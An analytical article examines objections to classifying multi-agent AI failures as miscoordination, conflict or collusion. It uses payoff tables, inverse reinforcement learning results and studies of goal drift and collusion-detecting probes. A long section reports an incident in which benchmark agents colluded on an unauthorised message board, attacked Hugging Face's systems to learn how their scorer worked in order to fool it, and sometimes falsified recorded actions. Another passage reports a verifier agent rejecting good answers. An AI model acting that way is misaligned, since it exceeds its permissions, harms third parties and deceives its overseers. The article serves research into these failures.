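# Objections to classifying multi-agent AI failures by the agents' incentives

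## What does it mean to classify multi-agent AI failures by incentives?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions with some independence to carry out a task, such as trading shares, setting petrol prices or steering a car. It usually acts for a person or an organisation, which the literature calls its principal. Such groups can fail in ways that tests of a single agent will not reveal. For example, two cars can together block an ambulance even though each follows the traffic rules it learned. Every customer can also end up paying more when two pricing programs interact, even if both do what their owners bought them for.

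*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides multi-agent AI failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It sorts them by the agents' incentives, meaning roughly how the agents' goals relate to one another, and by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate at all. The category doesn't depend on what caused the failure or how much damage it did.

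Other authors have adopted these categories. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from published sources, now uses them to describe multi-agent risk. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a legal paper, uses the same three categories to justify intervening when AI agents bargain with one another.

### The two questions

Hammond and colleagues classify a failure by first asking whether people wanted the agents to cooperate. People want agents in a warehouse to cooperate, but usually don't want agents in a market to, since customers benefit when sellers compete. Developers who use adversarial training, where one model attacks another so that the second learns to resist, also need the two models to remain rivals. If agents cooperate when people did not want them to, the failure is collusion and needs no further sorting.

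If people did want cooperation, the second question is whether the agents' goals are identical, partly overlapping or opposed. Hammond (2023), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about the unfinished report, framed this as a question about what sort of game the agents are playing. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A failure to cooperate is classed as miscoordination if the goals are identical and as conflict if they differ but overlap. Opposed goals get no category, and a payoff table shows why.

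### The three settings

In such a table, each row is a choice open to the first agent and each column is a choice open to the second. Each cell lists the first agent's payoff, then the second's. A higher number means the agent has achieved more of its own goal. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

In a common-interest setting, all agents rank the possible outcomes in the same order. For example, two self-driving cars might both have the goal of letting an ambulance through, and it can pass only if they move to the same side of the road.

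| | Second car moves right | Second car moves left |
|---|---|---|
| First car moves right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First car moves left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The cars fail to coordinate in the top right and bottom left cells. Both would prefer to be in a different cell, and they agree on which cells are better. Because the agents share one ranking, they can all recognise a best result, and Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination by how far the agents fall short of it. In this example, two results tie for best, so the cars can't use the payoffs to choose between them.

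Communication would solve this problem. If one car announces that it is moving right, it has no reason to lie, and the other has no reason not to follow. Miscoordination therefore persists mainly where agents cannot exchange enough information in time or do not realise they need to coordinate. It can also arise while agents are still learning, because when several act at once, it may be unclear whose action produced a good or bad result. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems grow more capable.

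Having identical goals is a stricter condition than it may sound. If two agents pursue a prize that only one can win, their goals are symmetric but not identical. Two members of a team that wins or loses as a whole do have identical goals, provided neither cares who scores. People rarely meet this standard, but a developer can give several AI agents exactly the same goal. A common-interest setting is most likely when a single principal deploys several agents on one job. Hammond and colleagues also treat nearly identical goals as the same. Their example is two autonomous cars with different owners, because a collision would harm both far more than overtaking could benefit either.

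In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. Hammond and colleagues hold that nearly all real interactions are like this. An example is two agents that manage fishing boats for different owners on the same lake.

| | Second agent takes little | Second agent takes much |
|---|---|---|
| First agent takes little | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First agent takes much | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

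The first agent does better by taking much, whatever the second agent does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the second takes little, and 1 instead of 0 if the second takes much. The same reasoning applies to the second agent, so both take much and end up at the bottom right with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had taken little.

That bottom right cell is the failure because it is not on the Pareto frontier. An outcome is on the frontier if no available change would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the frontier. They acknowledge that this is broader than the usual meaning of the word. It covers wars and lawsuits, but also the exhaustion of a shared resource. An AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later and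 cancel the rest, would be acting on the same kind of selfish incentive.

The definition of conflict is also narrower than ordinary speech in one respect. In the cell with payoffs of 4 and 0, one agent takes the fish and the other goes without. The losing agent's owner would call that a conflict, but it isn't one under the definition because the outcome lies on the frontier, where the only way to help the loser is to take something from the winner.

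The remaining setting is constant-sum, where one side's gain is always the other side's equal loss. Hide-and-seek is a simple case.

| | Hider goes left | Hider goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker looks left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Seeker looks right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

None of the four cells here is a failure. In each, raising one agent's number means lowering the other's, so all four lie on the frontier and the two agents have nothing to gain by working together. Among settings where people want cooperation, Hammond and colleagues leave out the constant-sum ones because agents cannot fail to achieve a joint gain that does not exist. The argument holds for two agents, but Hammond remarked in his talk that with more, smaller groups can still cooperate, as when two of three card players gang up on the third.

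The fishing table also describes collusion if we change the labels and keep the numbers. The two agents now set prices for rival shops, "takes little" means charging a high price, and "takes much" means undercutting. If both charge high prices, each shop earns 3. If only one undercuts, it earns 4 and its rival earns 0. If both undercut, the price war leaves each with 1. Customers do best in the price war, but the table doesn't include them. The top left cell, where each shop earns 3, is therefore the failure here, although it was the success for the fishing agents.

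Economists and lawyers generally use "collusion" for secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law or rule. Hammond and colleagues apply it to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They point out that it may be hard to attribute intent to a simple trading program, and that existing law may not cover what such programs do. Agents with complementary interests, not only competitors, can collude in this sense if people did not want that kind of cooperation.

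### The driving experiment

The ambulance in the first table comes from an experiment that Hammond and colleagues ran to show miscoordination between language models. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5, training each one further on a narrow set of examples. One version learned US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian conventions, under which they move left. GPT-4 generated the examples as question-and-answer pairs, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

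The two models then shared a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images turned each scene into a written description. Each driving model read the description and chose from a menu of simple actions, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. Neither model could learn from earlier encounters what the other would do. The researchers counted a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

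The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, or 77.5%. Base models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

That comparison is the main evidence, because the base models nearly always cleared the road, so a general inability to understand the scene cannot explain the 31 failures. Hammond and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models often disagreed about which side to take, as one would expect if the clash of conventions caused the failures. However, they describe no control runs with two models trained on the same country's rules, which would have shown whether the fine-tuning itself caused some of the failures. They add that the set-up is simple and may not reflect real vehicles, which have complex sensors and continuous steering. The experiment is good evidence that such a failure can happen between models that each know a workable rule, but it does not show how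 often it would happen on a road.

### The seven risk factors

"Miscoordination" describes how the two cars' goals stood to each other. It does not explain how the ambulance came to be stuck. For explanations of that kind Hammond and colleagues have a separate list of what they call risk factors, the mechanisms by which failures come about:

- Information asymmetries arise when some agents know things that others do not, as the seller of a used car knows its faults, and they can prevent agents from coordinating or from striking a bargain that would suit both.
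- Network effects turn a small change in one agent, or in the connections between agents, into a large change in the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures come from training, and from the choices of developers and users about which agents to keep, and they can favour traits such as deceptiveness or aggression.
- Destabilising dynamics occur when agents that adapt to one another enter feedback loops, endless cycles or chaotic behaviour.
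- Problems of commitment and trust keep agents from joint gains when they cannot make believable promises, while the power to make believable promises is also a power to make believable threats.
- Emergent agency is the appearance, in a collection of agents, of capabilities or goals that no single member has.
- Multi-agent security concerns the new methods and targets of attack that come with many interacting agents, for instance when someone splits a harmful task among several models that each seem safe.

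Hammond's talk included an eighth item, issues with training data. The published report covers undesirable traits that agents pick up from human data under the heading "selection pressures".

Hammond and colleagues list risk factors separately because they regard them as largely independent of the agents' incentives and of what people wanted from the system. Private information, for example, can cause miscoordination between two agents with the same goal or conflict between two agents with different goals. If it were a category alongside miscoordination and conflict, one failure would belong to two categories. A single failure can also involve several factors, as when private information starts a conflict, a feedback loop escalates it, and lack of trust keeps the parties from ending it. Some failures have little to do with anyone's goals, because agents may be incompetent or vulnerable to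 attack. Hammond and colleagues discuss such cases only under the risk factors.

Their own material includes several such cases. They present thirteen case studies and mark in a table which categories and risk factors each one illustrates. Five have risk factors but no category. In one of the five, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each round the researchers checked how well the model could answer factual questions about the original from the new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Errors accumulated even though no goals clashed and no pair of agents missed a chance to cooperate in any obvious sense. By contrast, they mark the driving experiment for miscoordination as well as for information asymmetries and selection pressures.

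### Goals, incentives and the principal's wishes

Hammond and colleagues call the basis of their classification the agents' "incentives" in the abstract, their "goals" in the overview, and their "objectives" in the chapter on the three categories. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, restates the categories as "incentive-grounded". These words are interchangeable in a payoff table, where one number represents both what the agent pursues and what the situation rewards. But a trained AI system can pursue something other than what its situation rewards, and either can differ from what the principal intended.

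An agent's goal is what it actually pursues. Its incentive is what its situation, its training or its principal (the person or organisation behind it) rewards. The principal's wishes are what the principal hoped to get from the agent. Suppose a firm has two robots in one warehouse and wants all the day's orders out by evening. Its software, however, scores each robot on the parcels that robot brings to the loading bay. One afternoon the robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle, neither backs out, and the orders go out late.

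The firm had one aim for both robots, so this failure is miscoordination if we classify it by the principal's wishes. It is conflict if we classify it by incentives, because each robot's score drops if it is the one to reverse, and both scores drop while the aisle stays blocked. To classify it by the robots' goals, we would have to find out what training left them pursuing, which could be their own scores, the firm's orders, or something that merely went along with a high score during training, such as never reversing.

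The driving experiment raises the same difficulty. If both models were trying to clear a path for the ambulance, as the researchers had in mind, the result was miscoordination. But the fine-tuning favoured obeying one country's rule. If each model was trying only to obey its rule, then both fully achieved their goals with one car on the right, the other on the left, and the ambulance stuck behind them. That outcome would lie on the Pareto frontier, so under a literal reading of the definitions, the agents did not fail.

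Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that an AI system acts according to the values and preferences of its principal. Two aligned agents can still ruin the lake they share, because their principals' interests clash. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), a mathematical study of AI systems that act for several people at once, therefore treats control, which concerns the relation between a principal and its agent, separately from cooperation among the agents. For both, it also separates alignment from capability, to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is bad at its job.

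### The objections

Some later papers use the three categories differently from Hammond and colleagues, or find them insufficient. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats the depletion of a reserve shared by several AI agents as a coordination failure, and cites another classification that puts it under miscoordination. Under the definitions above, exhausting a common resource is conflict. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a set of tests for groups of agents, criticises the scheme for naming failures without providing a way to measure, for example, how fast a false belief spreads. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, "strategic and incentive failures" are one heading among others.

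The fuller case against sorting failures by incentives is spread across Hammond and colleagues' own caveats, rival classifications and older theory. An observer may be unable to tell what an agent's goal is, and the goal may not stay fixed long enough for a classification to hold. If nearly all real interactions are mixed-motive, most failures of cooperation fall into one category, whose borders are hard to draw. Collusion depends on what people wanted rather than on how the agents' goals relate, so it may not be the same kind of category as the other two. Sorting failures by mechanism or by the resulting harm may also be more useful to someone who has to judge how likely a failure is, how bad it would be and whether to act.

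## Can an observer tell what the agents' goals are?

Suppose a town council invites two AI agents to bid, separately or jointly, for a contract to repair its roads. Neither agent bids by the deadline.

The failure would be miscoordination if one company owned both agents and wanted a single bid, but each agent expected the other to send it. It would be conflict if the agents worked for rival firms that could only profit by bidding together, but each held out for the larger share of the fee until it was too late. It would be collusion if the agents of two rival firms had agreed to boycott the tender so that the council would have to offer more, since the council did not want them to cooperate in that way.

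In every case the council sees two agents that did nothing, but the right response differs. A company that owns both agents can tell one of them to bid. Rival firms need a way to divide the fee, and a boycott is a matter for the competition authorities.

The council and the owners can say what they wanted, and company records show who owns each agent. But the record of a tender doesn't show what an agent was pursuing, so an investigator has to infer it from what the agent did. Both agents may also have wanted to bid but misread the deadline. To rule that out, the investigator needs to know what the agents want and how well they reason, and can't work out both from behaviour alone.

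### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

The mathematics comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. They represent the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. They represent the behaviour as a policy, which specifies the action the agent takes in each situation.

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions can fit the same policy, even if the agent always does what is best for its goal. The simplest example is a reward function that gives every action the same reward. All actions are then equally good, so any behaviour is optimal, including not bidding in an auction.

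An observer can narrow the possibilities by watching the agent in other situations. If it stays silent when the fee is £1 million but bids when the fee is £2 million, it isn't indifferent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing optimal behaviour across a wide enough range of environments removes this kind of ambiguity. The observer still can't tell whether the rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, but the agent prefers the same outcomes either way.

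Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns agents that may not reason well. They wanted to know how a machine could learn human preferences, but their proof applies to any agent with a policy. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, whatever process turns R into the agent's policy, p(R). The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They also give the observer an unrealistic advantage by assuming that it knows the whole policy, and so knows what the agent would do in every situation.

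For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. The observed behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour can give a useless answer. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations combines the planner that ignores its reward function with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. Both programs are barely longer than one that only describes the behaviour, whereas a realistic account of an agent's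 aims and biases takes more code.

An observer also can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Given the reward function −R, −p therefore produces the same policy as p does given R. An agent that competently pursues a goal behaves just like one that pursues the opposite goal and gets everything backwards. Reversing both signs takes very little code, so the two explanations are about equally simple. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim holds only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined.

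The reasoning about a single agent extends to two. Suppose both silent bidders have the reward function R, which is high if the council finds a contractor, so they are in a common-interest setting and have failed to coordinate. Now suppose the second agent has the reward function −R and a reversed planner, which acts on −R exactly as the original acted on R. Neither agent's behaviour changes in any situation, but their goals are now opposed and their rewards always add up to zero. That is a constant-sum setting, where Hammond and colleagues recognise no failure to cooperate. Other reward functions would also fit the behaviour, including ones that make the failure a conflict. An investigator who knew exactly how both agents behave in every situation still could not tell which description was right.

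The investigator could rule out this reversal by assuming that both agents reason in the same way, which is plausible for two copies of one model. Reversing both of them would leave their goals identical. But two silent bidders could also share the planner that ignores its reward function, and then their goals could be anything. The investigator therefore also has to assume that the agents are somewhat competent.

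Nobody would take the backwards bidder seriously in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the grounds for dismissing it come from what they call normative assumptions rather than from the behaviour. These are assumptions about how an agent reasons or what it is likely to want. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out reasonable judgements about goals, but an investigator who labels a failure as miscoordination or conflict relies on such assumptions, and those that work for people may not work for language models.

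### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

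Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents that used the message board had usually received one of these impossible tasks.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they were worried about the scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Stealing the answers would be the obvious motive for the attack, and Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she expected to find this.

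The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had. Someone who knew this and saw only their actions would naturally infer that they did not care about their scores, since they attacked a company instead of handing in the flags. Their written reasoning supports a different explanation, in which they cared a great deal about their scores but held a false belief about the scorer. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this confusion between preferences and faulty reasoning.

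The most detailed evidence about motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents read the transcripts and tag every reason each of the 100 appeared to have.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
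| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent received between three and four tags. When an AI analyst chose one main reason for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent could want the records for reasons other than finding a solution, such as learning how the scorer worked.

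Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags in detail, and they warn that these figures may contain errors. They also delegated most of the analysis to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analyst agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its reasoning look better than it was. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analyst agents had misled them on purpose.

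The transcripts are also imperfect. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. A search found no evidence that agents manipulated their written reasoning to fool the scorer. Still, written reasoning is itself a model output, and it may not match the process that determines the model's actions.

The finding about the scorer is therefore a fairly strong account of the reasons the agents wrote down, but a weaker account of the goals their training gave them. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

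### Did the agents have a coherent goal?

Agents' goals can only be compared if they are reasonably coherent. The incident gives mixed evidence on this.

Many agents risked their own tasks to help the others. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, hoping to learn something useful to the rest. One had a large budget left but expected the scorer to disqualify it, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and appears to have given in after a third agent pressed it to keep its word.

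*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents this as a puzzle. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the developers did not intend, could explain most of the incident, but it cannot easily explain why an agent would give up its own score. The post hypothesizes that OpenAI had trained the model in groups and rewarded the group's result. Similarly, a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, but they could not investigate whether this explained the behaviour.

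However, the sacrifices are weaker evidence of a shared goal than they seem. Suppose each agent values its own success at 1 and every other agent's at w. If w is 1 for all of them, they all want as many agents as possible to pass, which makes this a common-interest setting. If w is between 0 and 1, their interests only partly agree.

Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent would lose 0.01 expected successes by volunteering, and the others would gain 3 in total. It will therefore volunteer if w, the weight it gives another agent's success relative to its own, is above 1/300. Even an agent that valued its own success 200 times as much as any other agent's would volunteer.

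The numbers are invented, but many of the volunteers were in a similar position. The agents that recruited them looked for agents with little budget left, or told the volunteers they had nothing to lose because the scorer would reject them anyway. An agent with better prospects proposed a type of experiment that would help the others learn about the scorer, and set one up in its own run. But it removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its own task too high. This fits an agent that cares somewhat about others, but it doesn't show how much.

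Other observations are also inconclusive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, and most agents shared their discoveries without any clear benefit to themselves. But a few traded favours, which agents with identical goals would have little reason to do. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same research model, so differences in training are unlikely to explain much of this variation.

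Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and hoped to find something interesting to share with the others. This counts against the claim in *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post, that the agents were certain only achieving their goal mattered to their grader. *Liquid intelligence* (2026), presented as an unproven hypothesis, accepts that the agents had motivations but denies that these were organised like a person's. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) puts more weight on reward hacking and on persistence, which it describes as valuable but able to amplify misalignment.

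The evidence best supports something in between. The agents pursued particular aims, such as fooling the scorer, very consistently for days. They did not show similar consistency in how they weighed their own success against that of others, which is what distinguishes a common-interest setting from a mixed-motive one. This was one incident, mostly involving one research model and many impossible tasks, so it is weak evidence of how coherent language models' goals are in general.

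### Which category fits the incident?

Wijk and colleagues do not use the three categories, but their findings are enough to apply them. The agents cooperated although OpenAI did not want them to, so the attack was collusion. Hammond and colleagues ask what people wanted before they ask about the agents' goals. The objection therefore fails in this case, because an observer does not need to know whether each agent was pursuing its own score or the group's success.

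Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken assignments from other agents as instructions. If an agent joined the attack because it mistook another agent's message for an order from its principal, it is unclear whether to call that cooperation.

The agents' goals matter more for classifying clashes within the group. In one case, an agent asked the others to leave shared files alone, then found that someone had changed them anyway. Nobody wanted these agents to work together, so this was not a failure of desired cooperation. But the same clash could easily happen in a team of coding agents deployed by a company. If all of those agents would have done better by taking turns, the category would depend on their goals.

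| What the agents were pursuing | The attack on Hugging Face | The same clash in an authorised team |
|---|---|---|
| Each its own score | Collusion | Conflict |
| The success of the group | Collusion | Miscoordination |
| Whatever other agents assigned to them | Collusion, if obeying counts as cooperating | Depends on the assignments |
| No settled goal | Collusion | No clear category |

### Classifying by assigned goals

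One way to avoid the problem is to classify agents by the goals people gave them. Instructions and ownership are usually on record, so two investigators should reach the same answer. In the road tender, the council could ask each owner what it had told its agent to do. If one company had told both agents to make sure it won the contract, the failure would count as miscoordination. Assigned goals are also available before anything goes wrong, which helps anyone assessing a system before its release.

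The weakness of this approach is that agents can depart from their instructions. The ExploitGym instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. They gave the agents separate tasks and no reason to interact, so an observer who relied on them would have described OpenAI's request accurately but would not have expected the attack.

Agents with identical instructions do not necessarily have identical goals either. Some of the ExploitGym agents had the same task and formed teams to work on it. Each still had its own run to complete, so if each cared only about its own result, their goals were symmetric but not identical.

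An investigator would also have to decide whose instructions count when identifying an agent's goals. In a random sample of 30 agents from the message board, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. OpenAI had not authorised these assignments, but they may explain more of what the agents did than the original task does.

### Changing the incentives

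If the agents are still available, an investigator can rerun them, change one thing at a time and see how they respond. In the road tender, the three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Change | One owner, each agent waiting for the other | Rivals holding out for a larger share | Rivals boycotting the tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent can see whether the other has bid | One agent bids | No bid | No bid |
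| The council fixes an equal split for joint bids | No bid | Joint bid | No bid |
| The agents cannot communicate | No bid | No bid | At least one agent bids |

Such tests are much more informative than the original silence, but they depend on the agents understanding the change and responding sensibly. If an agent overlooked the notice about the other's bid, it would stay silent, and the investigator would wrongly rule out miscoordination. Two copies of one model might also keep up a boycott without communicating if each could predict what the other would do.

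More tests would not remove the need for assumptions about the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including every possible experiment, and still cannot identify its goal from that alone. With a modest assumption about the agent's competence, however, a few well-chosen tests can rule out most of the plausible explanations for its behavior.

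Agents may also behave differently if they think someone is testing them. The ExploitGym agents planned much of their activity around a check they knew about only from a paper on the benchmark. An investigator who changes the incentives needs to know what the agents believe the incentives are.

Sometimes a rerun is impossible. OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident and restricted access to it, so Wijk and colleagues could not question or test it. A useful experiment would have offered agents that expected to pass their own tasks a chance to help others at some loss to themselves. Their choices would have revealed much more about w than the sacrifices of agents with little to lose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR wants full investigations to examine how an agent would have behaved under different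 circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Looking inside the models

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. An investigator with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to detect collusion. They trained the probes on simulated committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then combined the probes' scores for all the agents in a group and tested the resulting detectors on different tasks without further training. In one task, agents playing blackjack secretly shared information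 about the cards through public signals.

Rose and colleagues tested four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On the blackjack task, the best detector for each model had a probability between 0.99 and 1.00 of rating a randomly chosen colluding game above a randomly chosen honest one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AI judges that read only the transcripts did much worse. Even when given examples from the detectors' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

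These results show that activations can be used to detect collusion that does not show in a transcript. But the scores are from the best detector for each model, and no single method was best on every task. Rose and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that no method is likely to be best in all cases when the observer does not know which agents are colluding. An investigator facing a new incident would have to choose a method without knowing how well it would work.

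The detectors were also less reliable when agents colluded without being told to. Rose and colleagues tested them in other researchers' environments, where collusion emerged by itself, and found that what the probes had learned carried over only partly. Reading transcripts is little help in such cases either. In one environment, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes. Rose and colleagues also cite Das and colleagues (2026) on agents that know they are being monitored. The probes still ranked most colluding groups above honest ones, but a detector with a fixed alarm threshold could miss many more of the colluding groups.

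A probe for goals would be harder to build. Rose and colleagues could label their training examples because they knew which agents had instructions to collude. A probe that distinguishes identical goals from partly overlapping ones would need examples of agents whose goals were already known, and an agent may not pursue the goal it is given. In the road tender, a collusion detector might reveal a boycott. If it found none, the council still would not know whether the agents had been waiting for each other or holding out for a larger share.

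## Do the goals stay fixed long enough to be classified?

Even if an investigator could establish two agents' goals, those goals might change within hours. An agent can drift away from its instructions during a long task. Its developer can retrain it, or its operator can give it a new prompt. A group of agents can also come to behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has. Any of these changes can make a classification out of date. Retraining and new prompts happen at known times, so an investigator can check the classification again then, but drift during a task has no such date.

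### One missed handover with two labels

Suppose a research firm uses two agents to answer clients' questions. A searcher finds answers and puts them in a shared folder, and a checker reviews them and sends them out. Both start with the goal of getting each client a correct answer quickly.

In the first hour, the searcher puts an answer in the folder, but the checker is waiting for a message and never looks there. In the third hour, the searcher again leaves an answer unsent. By now the checker has come to favour its own subtask of letting no doubtful answer through, and it ignores the new answer because the searcher has not attached sources. The payoffs below are invented, and the searcher's are listed first.

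| Outcome | First hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|
| The checker sends the answer after a quick look | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| The searcher adds sources and the checker sends the answer after a full check | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| The answer stays in the folder | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the first hour, both agents rank the three outcomes in the same order, so the missed handover is miscoordination. By the third hour, the failure is conflict, because the agents disagree about the quick look even though both would still prefer a full check to leaving the answer in the folder. The firm's records show an unsent answer both times, but an automatic message to the checker would fix only the first failure.

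Even if the checker's goals drift gradually, the label changes suddenly. Let d measure how far the checker's payoffs have moved from their first-hour values (d = 0) to their third-hour values (d = 1). The checker then values a quick look at 2 − 2d and a full check at 1 + d, so it prefers the quick look until d reaches 1/3. The agents rank the outcomes identically only up to that point. Small amounts of drift therefore don't change the label, which fits the decision by Hammond and colleagues to treat nearly identical goals as the same. If the checker drifted so far that it preferred sending nothing to every other outcome, the unsent answer would lie on the Pareto frontier and would no longer count as a failure to cooperate, although the client would still be waiting.

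Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent like the checker in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. It verifies its team's answers and keeps rejecting ones that are already good enough, which sends the team into repeated revisions. The researchers attribute this to the agent putting its role ahead of the overall task. When they trained another agent to watch a five-role team and intervene, the team's performance on search tasks rose by 5.34 points. An untrained supervisor made performance worse. The gain shows that a supervisor can correct some failures during a task, but it doesn't show that changed goals caused them, because a verifier that was bad at recognising good answers would also reject too many.

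### How much do agents drift during a task?

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested agents that managed a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, they told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. As the agent traded over several simulated quarters, it received news articles and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to adopt it.

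Arike and colleagues measured the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal, with and without pressure. The drift score was the difference, so an agent that went from 80% without pressure to 60% under pressure scored 0.2. The maximum was 1. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions.

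A firmer prompt telling the agent that this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift. Arike and colleagues then made the task harder by having agents pursue profits before returning to their main goal of low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a drift score of zero in all 240 runs, including those with 64 quarters of pursuing profits, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. Agents were generally worse at selling shares that no longer suited their goal than at buying the right ones. Not selling is a failure to act, as is a missed handover, so a test that counts only wrong actions might underestimate the problem.

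In the same simulation, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure in newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o mini drifted despite an even firmer prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the newer models' improvement.

This stability partly depended on the history the agents were given. Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction, whereas GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue in an emergency room, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after such a takeover. Agents in a group constantly read one another's work, so tests that start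 each agent with a clean history may overstate its stability. But inheriting another agent's entire history is a more severe test than reading a few of its messages.

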